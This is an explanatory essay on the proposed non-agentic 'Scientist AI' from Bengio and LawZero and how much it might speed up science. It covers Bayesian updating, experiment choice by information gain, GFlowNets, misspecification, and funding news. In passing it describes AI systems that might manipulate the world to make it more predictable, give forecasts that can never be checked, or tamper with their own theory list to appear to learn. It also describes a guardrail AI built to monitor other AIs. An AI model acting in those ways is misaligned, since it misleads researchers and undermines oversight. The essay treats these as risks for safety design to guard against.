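# How much could a non-agentic Scientist AI speed up science?

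## What is a Scientist AI, and what is it meant to do for science?

A Scientist AI is a proposed artificial intelligence that would explain data and answer questions with probabilities, without pursuing goals of its own. The Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, put the idea forward with twelve co-authors in February 2025. LawZero, a non-profit organisation that Bengio launched in Montréal that June, is trying to build one, but nobody had done so by December 2026.

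The Scientist AI proposal is mainly about safety. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI companies are building systems that people may fail to control, and proposes a kind of AI meant to be useful without that risk. Much of its usefulness is supposed to be in science. The paper claims that a Scientist AI could help researchers "dramatically accelerate scientific progress", with people still running the experiments.

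### What makes an AI an agent

The leading AI companies put much of their effort into agentic AI, systems that pursue goals by choosing and taking actions, such as booking a flight or repairing a program. In decision theory, an agent is anything that behaves as though it had beliefs and preferences and chose the action with the best expected result. Real agents only approximate this, so Bengio and colleagues use a looser definition based on three properties that come in degrees. The first is intelligence, the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. The second is affordances, their term for the means of acting on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but paralysed, can be as intelligent as anyone and have no affordances. The third is goal-directedness, preferring one outcome to another, all else being equal.

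A system is goal-directed if it favours some outcomes over others for a reason that is not in its data. A chess program is goal-directed because it favours winning over losing. A program that learned to sort photographs into cats and dogs simply by fitting the labels is not, but it becomes so if its makers give cats double weight. By this definition, a language model that has only learned to continue human text has no goals until its developers train it to follow instructions and please users. Even without that training, it can be used to run an agent if somebody writes a goal into its input and carries out its output.

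Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs intelligence, goals and a means of acting to become the danger they fear, so removing any one of these should prevent most of that danger. A Scientist AI would have no goals and could act only by returning a probability, but its intelligence could grow without limit. This makes the proposal interesting for research, because an AI made safe by limiting its intelligence would not discover much.

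### Prior, likelihood and posterior

The system would use Bayesian reasoning, holding several theories at once and shifting its confidence among them as evidence came in. For example, if a lamp doesn't light when switched on, the bulb may be dead or the power may be out. Bulbs die more often than the power fails, so before looking further one might give the dead bulb a probability of 90% and the power cut 10%. These starting probabilities are called the prior.

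Then one notices that the refrigerator is silent. A refrigerator with power hums perhaps half the time, and one without power never does. The silence therefore had a 50% chance of occurring if the bulb is dead and a 100% chance if the power is out. These figures are the likelihoods. Multiplying each prior by its likelihood gives 0.45 and 0.10. Scaled so that they add up to one, they put the dead bulb at 82% and the power cut at 18%, and that is the posterior. For a theory T and data D, with the vertical bar meaning "given":

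P(T | D) = P(D | T) × P(T) / P(D)

The posterior also yields predictions. Will the kettle work? It will if the bulb is dead and it won't if the power is out, so the answer is 82%. With many theories, one averages their predictions, each weighted by its posterior:

P(Y | X) = sum over all theories T of P(Y | X, T) × P(T | D)

Someone who had settled on the likelier theory would have been certain of a hot drink, which is the kind of overconfidence the design is supposed to prevent. The numbers can also be used to choose the next check. A glance at the street lights would nearly settle the matter, so it is more useful than another second of listening to the refrigerator.

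Everyday experience can supply a prior about light bulbs, but scientific theories need another source, and Bengio and colleagues use brevity. Every extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its prior probability, so a theory that is ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable and has to fit the data better to make up the difference. A theory's length depends on the language it is written in, and they concede that the choice of language is an important question they have not settled.

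### The design of February 2025

The first version has two main parts, a world model and an "inference machine". The world model generates theories to explain the data and gives each its posterior weight. The theories are statements about cause and effect, in ordinary or formal language, which people could read and question. They can involve causes that nobody has observed directly, as scientific hypotheses usually do. The inference machine takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is right, averaged over the theories. It keeps no memory between questions, so the same query always gets the same result.

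Bengio and colleagues use the board game Go to explain why they split the job in two. The rules of Go fit on one page of code, yet playing it well takes a large neural network and a great deal of computing. If the world is at all like this, a system could learn the short description from real data, use it to generate as many synthetic examples as the computers allow, and train the inference machine on those. Needing less real data would help a lot in science, where a single measurement may take weeks. But Go is a favorable example because the programmers already know the rules. Bengio and colleagues note that this approach has generally done less well where the system must learn the model too.

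Nobody can list every theory, let alone average over them all, so the plan is to approximate. One way is to use GFlowNets, neural networks trained to sample varied candidates with probability proportional to a score. If the score is prior times likelihood, the network samples good theories often and still samples their serious rivals. Researchers have sampled causal models this way, but only for specialised problems whose theories are short enough for a network far smaller than today's leading AI models. Whether the method scales "remains to be shown", in the authors' words, and much of the scientific promise depends on it.

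### The version of mid-2026

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, turned the design into a pipeline that starts with the data. Before training, a step called contextualization marks each item as either a fact or something that somebody said. Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI SAFETY*, give the example of a company that states on a certain date that its product is safe. The dataset records that the company made the statement, and the system has to judge from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

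This scheme would suit science rather well. It counts direct measurements as facts, but would record a journal article's claim that a drug works as a report by its authors. That report could be the result of a real effect, a fluke or a badly run trial. So far, Bengio and colleagues have specified what contextualization must achieve, but have not provided an algorithm that does it.

The Predictor, formerly called the inference machine, is the pipeline's central component. Given a context x and a statement y, it returns Q(y | x), its estimate of the posterior probability that y is true. It can do this in one quick pass or with a second learned part, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements for the Predictor to weigh and average over. Bengio and colleagues compare these statements to the sketch of a proof. A conjecture may seem as likely to be false as true until someone outlines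 a plausible argument, which makes it possible to judge the conjecture with more confidence. The Explainer matters for research because it generates hypotheses, which was roughly the world model's role in 2025.

Two other components connect the Predictor to the outside world. The Scaffold is ordinary, auditable code that calls the Predictor and other tools and controls how their answers are used. Any agency the system needs is supposed to be in this code. The Guardrail is the Predictor used to estimate how much releasing an answer or taking an action would raise the probability of a specified harm, compared with abstaining. If the increase exceeds a set threshold, the system gives no answer.

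Bengio and colleagues use "honest" narrowly, to mean that the Predictor's answers depend on the prior, the data and the kinds of model it can represent, and not on any effects the answers might have. An honest Predictor can still be wrong if the data are thin, the prior is bad, or the true theory is not among those it considers (misspecification). The central theorem of the 2026 paper is that, under stated assumptions, training is unlikely to produce a dangerous Predictor. The theorem does not establish whether the Predictor is good at chemistry, which a laboratory would also need to know.

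### Training that ignores consequences

The Predictor's training is supposed to keep it free of goals. Most advanced AI systems go through reinforcement learning, in which a network tries different behaviours and training makes the well-rewarded ones more likely. Bengio and colleagues rule out any reward that depends on the effects of the Predictor's answers. In their method, which they call consequence-invariant training, the objective and every adjustment to the network depend only on a fixed dataset and the prior.

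If a system gives a new drug a 5% chance of working and the company drops it, nobody will find out whether the forecast was wrong. A system rewarded for its long-run record could drift towards such forecasts because they never lower its score. Bengio and colleagues raised the general worry in 2025 that an AI aiming for long-term accuracy might find it useful to make the world more predictable. Consequence-invariant training forbids grading the Predictor on whether its advice turned out well, so the dropped drug brings it neither reward nor penalty. Laboratory results can presumably still enter a later dataset as observations, because the research cycle described in 2025 depends on it.

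Forecasts can also make themselves true, even with careful training. A confident prediction that a line of research will fail can cause that failure by scaring off funders. The 2025 design handles this by asking about a hypothetical world in which the answer has no influence, for example because someone deletes it before anyone reads it.

Philosophers and computer scientists have long called an AI that only answers questions an "oracle", and Bengio and colleagues cite 2012 work by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom on controlling one. In the same year, the charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky argued for "tool AI", software that works out the options and leaves the choice to a person, much as a map program suggests a route. According to the 2026 paper, the older oracle research tried to find ways to contain a superintelligence once it existed. LawZero instead wants to train the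 system so that preferences are very unlikely to form.

### The claim about science

Bengio and colleagues foresee three main uses for a Scientist AI. It could be a tool for human scientists in healthcare and other fields. It could be a guardrail that checks the actions of agentic AI before they happen. It could also help researchers find out whether and how people can build a safe superintelligence.

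In research, a Scientist AI forms competing theories from the data and proposes experiments to tell them apart. People run or simulate the experiments, and the results go back into the data for the next round. Bengio and colleagues add that most investigations stay within one field, so a narrow Scientist AI that knows only that field might be enough for now.

The precedents in the 2025 paper, chiefly the prediction of protein structures, support the claim that a system without goals can generate hypotheses and design good experiments, so research does not need agentic AI. They leave open the bolder claim that such a system would speed science up dramatically, because a tool can do its own job very well and still save little time if the delay is in another part of the research.

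"Dramatically" comes with no number or unit. It could mean fewer experiments per discovery, more discoveries per year, or less time from an idea to an approved medicine, and a large gain in one of these can come with little gain in another. Neither Bengio nor LawZero appears to have offered a figure since. Bengio and colleagues mention hypothesis generation and "scientific work" among the things a Predictor would be good for when they introduce the 2026 version, but they don't say how good it would be at them.

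### LawZero's money and plans

LawZero began with US$30 million and had passed US$35 million by the time of a grant reported in The Logic's *Gates Foundation backs Bengio's LawZero for AI safety research*. In February 2026 the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support it, and *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported a fundraising campaign to take the staff past 200. On 16 September, Canada and Germany committed up to 300 million Canadian dollars (LawZero, 2026). That figure is a maximum, although BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026) treated the full amount as secured. The money will pay for an office in Berlin, a larger research team and dedicated computing capacity in Canada.

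Most of the public attention has gone to the guardrail, an AI that watches other AIs and blocks them. Digital Journal's *Yoshua Bengio's answer to AI you can't govern is another AI* (2026) focused on it when covering the safety argument in LawZero's July press release, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026). The guardrail is also due to arrive first. LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). That article mentions benefits in hospitals and laboratories but names no scientific project, though LawZero may have one it has not publicised.

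Starting with the guardrail follows the 2025 plan, in which the team would first adapt an existing language model into a guardrail and, in the long term, train a Scientist AI from scratch. If the 2027 products belong to the first stage, they will provide some evidence about catching harmful actions but little about whether the full design can do science.

### What can stand in for a system that does not exist

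Any estimate of the speedup has to borrow its evidence from other systems, and there are three sorts worth borrowing from.

Narrow predictors are the closest to the idea of a Scientist AI. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting a protein's shape from its sequence, has no goals in Bengio's sense and takes no actions. It shows that a system that only predicts can be very useful to scientists. But it answers one type of question and does not produce causal theories that a person could read and test.

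Bayesian methods for choosing experiments are mathematically the closest to a Scientist AI. They pick the next measurement by calculating what it is likely to reveal or improve, and researchers have measured their performance against other ways of choosing. But a human expert normally writes down the candidate models beforehand. A Scientist AI would have to come up with the theories itself, and results from well-defined problems are weak evidence of how well it would do this.

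Language-model systems have the breadth that the other two lack. They can read across a literature and suggest what to try next. Zitnik (2026) reports in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* that several have produced findings later confirmed in the laboratory, though the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". The problem with these systems is how they are trained. Bengio writes in *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* that a model usually learns first to imitate human writing and then goes through several kinds of reinforcement learning. It practises reasoning on problems with checkable answers, learns to complete tasks by acting, and learns to behave in ways that human raters approve of.

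Consequence-invariant training clearly rules out learning by acting and learning to please. It is less clear whether it rules out practice on checkable problems, because the reward there depends on whether an answer is correct and need not involve any effect on the world. But the long-term plan of 2025 was to use neither reinforcement learning nor imitation of human text. A Scientist AI built to that plan would share neither training stage with the language models whose successes people might cite in its favor.

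Those successes therefore carry over only in part. When a language model finds a good hypothesis, this proves that software can do the task, but not that software trained by LawZero's rules could. Failures also carry over only in part, since a model may bluff because of the very training that the proposal would remove. The most relevant tests are those in which a model only states how likely an experimental result is. Even an impressive result from an agent that plans and runs a project for days is much weaker evidence, because it is hard to tell how much of it came from knowledge and how much from having learned to act.

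## How would a system that does not act propose experiments?

A Scientist AI would not run experiments itself, but people could ask it which experiment to run next. Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that choosing an experiment is a prediction problem. If a system can predict how an experiment would turn out under each competing theory, those predictions are enough to calculate how well the experiment would tell the theories apart. No part of the system has to learn by trial and error in a laboratory.

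### The research cycle

Each round starts from a field's data and the posterior over the theories that could explain them. A separate network, the experiment generator, samples a set of experiments that are likely to distinguish between those theories. People run or simulate the experiments, and the new data update the posterior for the next round.

Suppose the tomato plants in a greenhouse are turning yellow. Theory A is that the soil lacks nitrogen, theory B is that a fungus is attacking the roots, and theory C is that the gardener has been overwatering. Experiment 1 is to give a few plants fertiliser and see whether they recover. Experiment 2 is to move a few plants into stronger light. The table gives the probability of each theory and the chance of recovery in each experiment if that theory is true.

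| Theory | Probability now | Recovery in experiment 1 | Recovery in experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (nitrogen) | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| B (fungus) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| C (water) | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Most gardeners would try the fertiliser, because the theories predict different results for it and similar results for the light. The formal method quantifies that judgement, which helps when there are thousands of candidate experiments and nobody has good intuitions about them.

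### How much an experiment can teach

Dennis Lindley worked out the number in 1956, when he used information theory to compare experiments, as Loredo (2004) recounts in *Bayesian Adaptive Exploration*. It rests on entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If an experiment comes out positive with probability p, the entropy of its outcome is

H(p) = −p × log2(p) − (1 − p) × log2(1 − p)

This equals 1 bit for a fair coin, about 0.47 bits when p is 0.9 or 0.1, and zero when the outcome is certain. The expected information gain of an experiment x is the entropy of its predicted outcome y, minus the average entropy the outcome would have under each theory:

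EIG(x) = H[P(y | x, D)] − sum over all theories T of P(T | D) × H[P(y | x, T)]

The subtraction removes uncertainty that has nothing to do with the theories. For example, the outcome of tossing a coin in the greenhouse is unpredictable, but it wouldn't help explain the yellow leaves. It has an entropy of 1 bit under every theory, so the two terms cancel and the gain is zero. A good experiment has an outcome that is hard to predict now but would be easy to predict if we knew which theory was right.

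For experiment 1, the overall probability of recovery is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.58, so the outcome has an entropy of 0.981 bits. The average entropy under the three theories is 0.575 bits, so the gain is about 0.41 bits. For experiment 2, the two entropies are 0.997 and 0.980 bits, so the gain is about 0.02 bits.

If the gardener runs experiment 1 and the plants recover, the probabilities of A, B and C become about 0.78, 0.05 and 0.17. If the plants don't recover, fungus becomes the most likely theory, at 0.64. The gain also equals the average fall in uncertainty about the theories. That uncertainty starts at 1.49 bits and drops to 0.94 if the plants recover or 1.27 if they don't. Weighted by how likely each result is, the average drop is again 0.41 bits.

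Maximising this quantity is still the common approach, according to *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026). The best general account of the method and its problems is *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023). It explains that anyone who can draw a theory at random and simulate an outcome under it can, in principle, estimate the gain. This suits a Scientist AI, whose theories might be paragraphs of text without equations. The review also notes that scientists have made fairly modest use of the method, despite its promise for almost every quantitative field. It attributes this mainly to the amount of computation the method requires, but also to a shortage of expertise, late guidance from regulators and old disputes over Bayesian statistics.

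The formula leaves out the price of each experiment. If experiment 1 cost thirty times as much as experiment 2, the gardener would learn more per pound from experiment 2. It also matters what the information is about. Bengio and colleagues aim for information about theories, but a doctor may only want to know whether a drug works, and an experiment that settles a dispute about its mechanism might not help with that. The framework can account for both price and subject. Rainforth and colleagues describe versions that target future predictions or use another measure of value, but somebody has to choose the target.

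### Too many experiments to list

With two experiments, one can calculate the gain from each and compare them. But a laboratory that can test any five of 100 compounds together, each at one of ten doses, has about 7.5 trillion possible experiments, not counting choices of temperature or cell type. Scoring them all would be impractical, so Bengio and colleagues propose training the experiment generator to produce good experiments directly.

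The generator needs a score to learn from, and calculating the true gain for every practice attempt would be too slow. The plan is therefore to train one more network, an information-gain estimator, which reads the description of an experiment and returns its approximate gain. Its training data would be synthetic, and producing each example takes three steps:

1. An exploratory version of the current generator proposes an experiment.
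2. The Scientist AI draws a relevant theory from its posterior.
3. Taking that theory to be true, the Scientist AI draws an outcome for the experiment.

The Scientist AI then calculates how much more probable the outcome is under the chosen theory than it is overall, and the logarithm of that ratio becomes the target for the estimator:

log2 [ P(y | x, T) / P(y | x, D) ]

Suppose the three steps produce experiment 1, theory A and a recovery. Recovery had a probability of 0.9 under theory A and 0.58 overall, so the target is log2(0.9 / 0.58), or about 0.63 bits. If they had produced theory B and a recovery, the target would have been about −2.54 bits. Individual targets are noisy and some are negative, but their average over many draws is 0.41 bits, which is the gain. A network trained to minimise squared error on such targets will learn to predict a value near that average. Because similar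 experiments have similar gains, it can also score experiments outside its training data.

People run real experiments only after the experiment generator has finished training, so the training needs no laboratory and costs little. The drawback is that the generator learns which experiments would be informative if the Scientist AI's theories were roughly right.

### Sampling in place of maximising

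The generator would be a GFlowNet, which builds each candidate piece by piece. With R for the score, a trained GFlowNet follows the rule

P(x) = R(x) / (sum of R over all candidates)

The network's choices are like water flowing through branching pipes, where the flow to each experiment equals its score. Suppose an experiment consists of a drug and a dose. Drug 1 scores 4 at the high dose and 2 at the low dose, and drug 2 scores 1 at either. The scores total 8, and drug 1 accounts for 6 of that, so the network should choose drug 1 with probability 6/8 and then the high dose with probability 4/6. The probability of choosing both is 4/8, which is that experiment's share of the total. In a real problem, nobody knows the total for each branch. The network learns to estimate these totals from the candidates it tries, adjusting them until the flow into each junction matches the flow out, so it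 never has to add up the scores of trillions of experiments.

In the greenhouse, if the score is the gain, a trained GFlowNet would propose the fertilier about 96% of the time and the light about 4%, while a system trained to maximise its reward would propose the fertiliser every time. The difference matters little with two candidates, but it grows when many experiments are almost equally good. If one experiment had a gain of 0.41 bits and ten others had 0.40, the maximiser would always propose the first, while the GFlowNet would spread its proposals almost evenly over all eleven. This is useful for a laboratory that runs experiments in batches. It also helps when the estimated gains contain errors, since the experiment with the highest estimate is often one whose gain has been overestimated. Bengio and colleagues also favour matching the reward for safety, because maximising it can lock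 a system into a single way of scoring well, including a bad one, whereas matching it means looking for all the ways.

Proportional sampling may mostly pick mediocre experiments if they greatly outnumber the good ones. If a hundred experiments had a gain of 0.41 bits and a million had a gain of 0.02, the generator would pick one of the hundred only 0.2% of the time. Using the fourth power of the gain as the score would raise that to about 95%, but it would also make the generator behave more like a maximiser. Bengio and colleagues ask only that the probability of picking an experiment increase with its gain, so their proposal allows either choice.

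### Dangerous experiments and tampering

The gain formula doesn't account for harm, so it could give a high score to releasing a new virus in a city, because epidemiologists would learn a great deal from it. Bengio and colleagues therefore apply the guardrail to the experiment generator too. The guardrail identifies the plausible interpretations of a safety rule and blocks any proposal that is too likely to break at least one of them.

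Averaging over theories helps here. If a theory with a 5% probability implies that an experiment would end in disaster, that 5% counts towards the estimated risk. But the guardrail can only use theories that the system has generated. Informative experiments tend to have outcomes that are hard to predict, so the guardrail will often have to assess experiments in areas where the system has little knowledge.

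The guardrail may also reject any question whose premise is extremely improbable, because a probability calculated on a nearly impossible premise can be almost anything. Bengio and colleagues recommend this especially where harm could result. A laboratory that applied the rule more widely could exclude some questions about theories that would overturn a field, since such theories usually look unlikely at first.

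Tampering is a subtler danger. In the greenhouse, the quickest way to reduce uncertainty about the theories would be to delete theories B and C from the computer. This would remove all 1.49 bits, more than any experiment could, but teach nobody anything. A generator that scored proposals only by how much they reduced the system's uncertainty might score such tricks highly. The 2025 paper therefore excludes tampering from what counts as an experiment, and treats the AI's own computations as outside the hypothetical world where the experiment takes place, so nothing an experimenter does in that world can change the list of theories.

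The second half of the rule is clear enough, but the first half depends on recognising tampering with things other than the AI's own code. Recalibrating an instrument and excluding bad samples are normal parts of research, but either could also be used to get a neater answer than the facts support. People reading the proposals would have to catch such cases, at least at first.

### What the calculation costs

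The gain takes a lot of computing to estimate because it contains one average inside another. Each simulated outcome requires an estimate of that outcome's overall probability, which is itself an average over all the theories. Rainforth and colleagues explain that with the standard technique, the mean squared error falls no faster than the amount of computing raised to the power −2/3. Cutting the typical error tenfold therefore takes about 1,000 times as much computing, compared with 100 times for an ordinary average.

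Designing experiments can take hours of computing even for small problems. In *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025) ran standard Bayesian design on eight processor cores. Choosing five times to take a blood sample, and updating the model after each, took under six minutes. Choosing 30 places to measure a signal, to locate two hidden objects on a plane, took almost 12 hours. Most of that time must have gone on updating the posterior, because a version that picked its measurements at random and updated somewhat differently took even longer. Twelve hours is short compared with an experiment that lasts weeks, but this problem had only four unknown numbers.

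Newer methods avoid the inner average by training a network to predict the overall probability of an outcome in a single pass. In theory, this restores the ordinary rate of convergence. A Scientist AI would already have such a network, the Predictor, which is one reason to think the plan could work at scale.

This shortcut creates a bias, though. Rainforth and colleagues show that replacing the true overall probability with an approximation gives an upper bound on the gain, so its errors make experiments look more informative than they are. Suppose the Predictor put the overall chance of recovery in experiment 2 at 0.8, when its own theories imply 0.53. The estimated gain of this nearly useless experiment would rise from 0.02 to 0.28 bits. Bengio and colleagues accepted in 2026 that a network's quick answers can be incoherent in this way, and the Explainer is partly meant to make them more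 consistent. Until it does so reliably, the generator could favour experiments that score well only because the Predictor's answers about them are inconsistent.

### One experiment at a time or a planned series

Traditional Bayesian design is greedy, meaning it picks the experiment with the largest immediate gain, runs it, and repeats. This usually works better than fixing the whole programme in advance, because each choice can use the results so far. But it misses experiments that are useful only in combination.

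For example, a hospital might want to know whether two patients have the same strain of a bacterium, when the two possible strains are equally common. Testing either patient alone reveals nothing about whether the strains match, so each test has an information gain of zero. The two tests together answer the question, but a greedy method, which scores experiments one at a time, would choose an experiment worth only 0.02 bits over either of them.

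Drawing a batch from the generator causes the opposite problem. Each experiment in the batch may look good alone but repeat what another will reveal. In the greenhouse, a second fertiliser trial is worth about 0.18 bits after a first one has succeeded, less than half its original value. The cycle Bengio and colleagues describe scores experiments one at a time, so it would have both problems unless the generator learned to propose whole programmes of experiments.

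The usual solution is to train a policy, a network that takes the results so far and returns the next experiment, to maximize the total information gain over the whole series. Rainforth and colleagues report that one such method, deep adaptive design, has chosen better experiments than greedy methods, and almost instantly, because the heavy computing is done beforehand. Some of these policies are trained by reinforcement learning with information gain as the reward, which is awkward for a project meant to avoid reinforcement learning agents.

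### When none of the theories is right

The most serious limit is misspecification, where none of the candidate theories is true. Expected information gain measures how much an experiment would teach if one of them were true. When none is, the method can recommend the wrong experiments, and the results may not reveal the mistake. The posterior represents uncertainty about which theory in the set is right, but not about whether the set contains the right one. Rainforth and colleagues warn that the procedure sometimes keeps choosing nearly identical experiments and produces a poor dataset.

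*Characterizing the robustness of Bayesian adaptive experimental designs to active learning bias* (Sloman, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2022) describes an extreme case, in which the model assumes that y changes with x along a straight line. The most informative measurements are then always at the two ends of the range, and if the noise level is fixed, the best sequence of measurements does not depend on the results. An experimenter could write out the whole list in advance, and even a strange reading would not change it.

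Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, measured the effect in simulations. They generated data from the curve y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², plus a little noise, for x between −4 and 4. They used each method to choose ten measurements, fitted a model to them, and tested how well it predicted y at points drawn evenly from the whole range. Choosing by information gain led to about the same error as choosing at random when the model had the right shape, but did worse when the model was a straight line. It also did worse after they made the true curve more complicated, although the size of the gap was unstable.

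Some arithmetic on their curve shows how this happens. The true values at the two ends are −15 and 1, and the line through those points is y = 2x − 7. In the middle of the range, where the true value is 1, the line predicts −7. Tang and colleagues split the error of a fitted model into three parts. With f* for the truth, f̄ for the best model of the assumed shape and f̂ for the model actually fitted, the split is

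mean (f̂ − f*)² = mean (f̄ − f*)² + mean (f̂ − f̄)² + 2 × mean (f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)

Leaving noise aside, the parts for this line are 5.7, 28.4 and 0. The 5.7 comes from assuming a straight line, and no data could reduce it. The 28.4 comes entirely from measuring in the wrong places. An experimenter who spread many measurements evenly would get close to 5.7, a sixth of the total, though this ratio is for an ideal case and Tang and colleagues did not measure it. The error is dangerous because the bad line passes almost exactly through all the data that the method chose to collect, so a researcher who checked the fit would find it excellent.

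Tang and colleagues found a similar pattern in harder problems. In one, the task was to locate two sound sources with 30 measurements, using a model with the wrong background level and source strengths. The prediction error rose slightly as measurements chosen by information gain accumulated. They suspect that the third part of the error contributes in models of this kind, with mistakes from fitting adding to those built into the model.

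Faulty readings can do similar damage. In the search for two hidden objects, Barlas and colleagues gave each reading a 30% chance of coming out too low. In the run they show, standard design failed to find both objects, though it succeeded with clean data. Standard design still worked well when the only error was assuming somewhat too little noise. The harm therefore depends on the kind and size of the error, as Sloman and colleagues also found when they varied how far the assumed model was from the truth.

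All three studies used simulated problems with a handful of unknowns, and Sloman is an author of each. They are good evidence that the effect exists, and the straight-line case follows from mathematics. But they can't show how often the effect would occur in a system with thousands of theories about cell biology.

### Remedies

The simplest remedy is to assume more noise than one expects. Sloman and colleagues found that this reduced the bias, though it also makes the model learn less from each reading.

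Tang and colleagues change the score by multiplying the information gain by two factors. One favours measurements that resemble the cases people want to predict, and the other favours places where the fitting error is likely to offset the error built into the model. This gave the lowest error in their main tests, but with other settings it sometimes did worse than random choice. They leave how to choose the settings to future work.

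Barlas and colleagues change how the model learns. They replace the likelihood with a loss, a number that says how badly a theory fits an observation:

new probability ∝ prior × exp(−ω × loss)

If the loss is the negative logarithm of the likelihood and ω is 1, this is ordinary Bayesian updating. A smaller ω makes the model learn more slowly, and a suitable loss gives less weight to readings that look like outliers. The method uses the same loss to choose the next experiment, so suspect outcomes also count for less in that choice. It was often better than standard design when the data contained outliers, but it did worse in the blood-sampling problem when the model was right. A Scientist AI could not simply adopt it, because the 2026 safety argument assumes a Predictor that approximates the ordinary posterior.

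The system can also deliberately choose experiments that are likely to expose a failing model. Catanach and Das (2023) propose a score that favours such experiments in *Metrics for Bayesian Optimal Experiment Design under Model Misspecification*. On the straight-line problem, a single measurement in the middle would have exposed the failure.

Adding more theories is the remedy that best fits the spirit of a Scientist AI. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024), in *Optimal experimental design*, call it natural to enlarge the model until it can describe the data more closely. Bengio and colleagues put no limit on the length of a theory, so in principle the set always includes the line, the curve and the theory that the meter is broken. This is their best answer to the problem, but it works only if the system generates the right theory, since a theory that never appears in the samples has no influence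 on which experiment comes next.

Sampling would also help, perhaps by luck. On the straight-line problem, the gain is lower in the middle of the range than at the ends, but still well above zero. A generator that sampled in exact proportion to the gain would, in the long run, measure near the middle about a third as often as near the ends. Anyone who plotted the data would then easily see that the line is wrong. Raising the gain to a high power to avoid mediocre experiments would remove much of this protection.

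### Is the experiment generator an agent?

The experiment generator is built to propose experiments that score highly for being informative. It therefore seems to have a goal, though a narrow and fairly benign one, much like a photograph classifier whose makers give cats double weight.

Bengio and colleagues nevertheless say that a non-agentic system can carry out the research cycle. Their main argument is that the generator would learn from a score that the Scientist AI calculates from its own theories, so no real event could raise or lower that score during training. A reinforcement learning agent in a laboratory, by contrast, would change the world and be rewarded for what happened. The generator also has hardly any means of acting, because it can only write down a proposal.

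They warn that asking a Scientist AI for plans of action may still introduce a degree of agency, and that sampling highly rated plans could come to resemble maximising a reward. Their defences are the guardrail and the hypothetical framing they also use against self-fulfilling forecasts. They also argue that people might safely operate an openly agentic AI if its knowledge and means of acting are narrow enough, and give robotic equipment for drug discovery as an example. In the 2026 version, any such agency belongs in the Scaffold.

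In effect, their answer is that the generator is harmless, whether or not it counts as an agent. I think most readers would accept that for a network that proposes single experiments in one field, but the case weakens as the generator improves. A version that planned a long series of experiments would need to anticipate its own later choices. Rainforth and colleagues note that this planning problem has the same mathematical form as reinforcement learning, with information gain as the reward.

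The whole research cycle is harder to classify as agentic or non-agentic than the generator alone. Bengio and colleagues explain that somebody could turn a Scientist AI into an agent by repeatedly feeding its outputs and the new observations back into the next question. The research cycle is similar, since each round of proposals depends on observations from earlier rounds. But the results enter through the dataset rather than a running memory, and people decide which proposals to carry out. A laboratory that let robots run every proposal automatically would remove the second difference.

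## Can such a system produce new hypotheses worth testing?

The experiment generator can only distinguish between theories a Scientist AI already has, so the research cycle depends on where those theories come from. In the 2025 design, the world model samples short causal theories from the posterior. In the 2026 design, the Explainer proposes statements for the Predictor to evaluate.

### From reports to a hypothesis

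Suppose clinics in three towns report outbreaks of stomach illness in the same week. The Explainer might propose a statement that none of the clinics made, such as "farm run-off has got into the reservoir that supplies all three towns". Suppose also that each town has a 5% chance of an outbreak in an ordinary week, and that a contaminated reservoir would raise this to 60%. The probability of three outbreaks at once is then 1 in 8,000 without contamination and about 22% with it. Even with a prior of only 1 in 1,000, contamination would have a posterior of 63%, which is high enough to justify testing the water.

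Bengio and colleagues assume that hidden facts of this kind will usually beat rival explanations, because one cause behind many reports takes fewer words to describe than a separate story for each. They also require that whenever a source asserts something, the Explainer considers the statement that the source is right. Published theories therefore become candidates automatically, and the Predictor can weigh them against direct measurements without deferring to the scientific consensus. But this rule doesn't cover theories that no source has asserted, so the Explainer has to come up with those itself.

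The Scaffold might help the system produce new hypotheses. The 2026 paper gives creative thought as an example of something that may need agency, and proposes putting that agency in the Scaffold. Ordinary code could call the Explainer thousands of times, keep the most likely statements and ask for variations on them. This would supply a little of the trial and error that the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues discovery requires.

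### Many theories or the best one

A simpler system would return the single most probable theory, or the top few, but the top few may all be versions of the same idea. Suppose three versions of theory A, differing only in detail, have a probability of 15% each, and eleven unrelated theories have 5% each. The three most probable theories are all versions of A, yet there is a 55% chance that A is wrong. If the system instead drew three theories in proportion to their probabilities, it would include at least one rival to A 91% of the time.

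Sampling is less likely to include the true theory, though, which is among the top three 45% of the time but among three random draws only 25% of the time. A laboratory that trusted the probabilities and wanted a quick success should test theories in order of probability. Sampling is better for finding an experiment that separates A from its rivals, since the system needs some rivals to do that. It also offers some protection when the probabilities are unreliable.

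Researchers have tried this most often on molecules, where the hypothesis is that a certain molecule will work. In *Biological Sequence Design with GFlowNets*, Moksh Jain and colleagues (2022) used a GFlowNet, the type of network proposed for generating experiments, to design short proteins that kill microbes. They scored the designs with a trained classifier instead of laboratory tests. The best designs scored about as well as those from the strongest competing method, which used reinforcement learning, and they were more varied and less like known proteins. In *GFlowNets for AI-Driven Scientific Discovery* (2023), Jain and colleagues argued for this variety because a computer's score is only a rough guide to what will happen in a cell. When the score is wrong about one design, near-copies of that design will tend to fail too.

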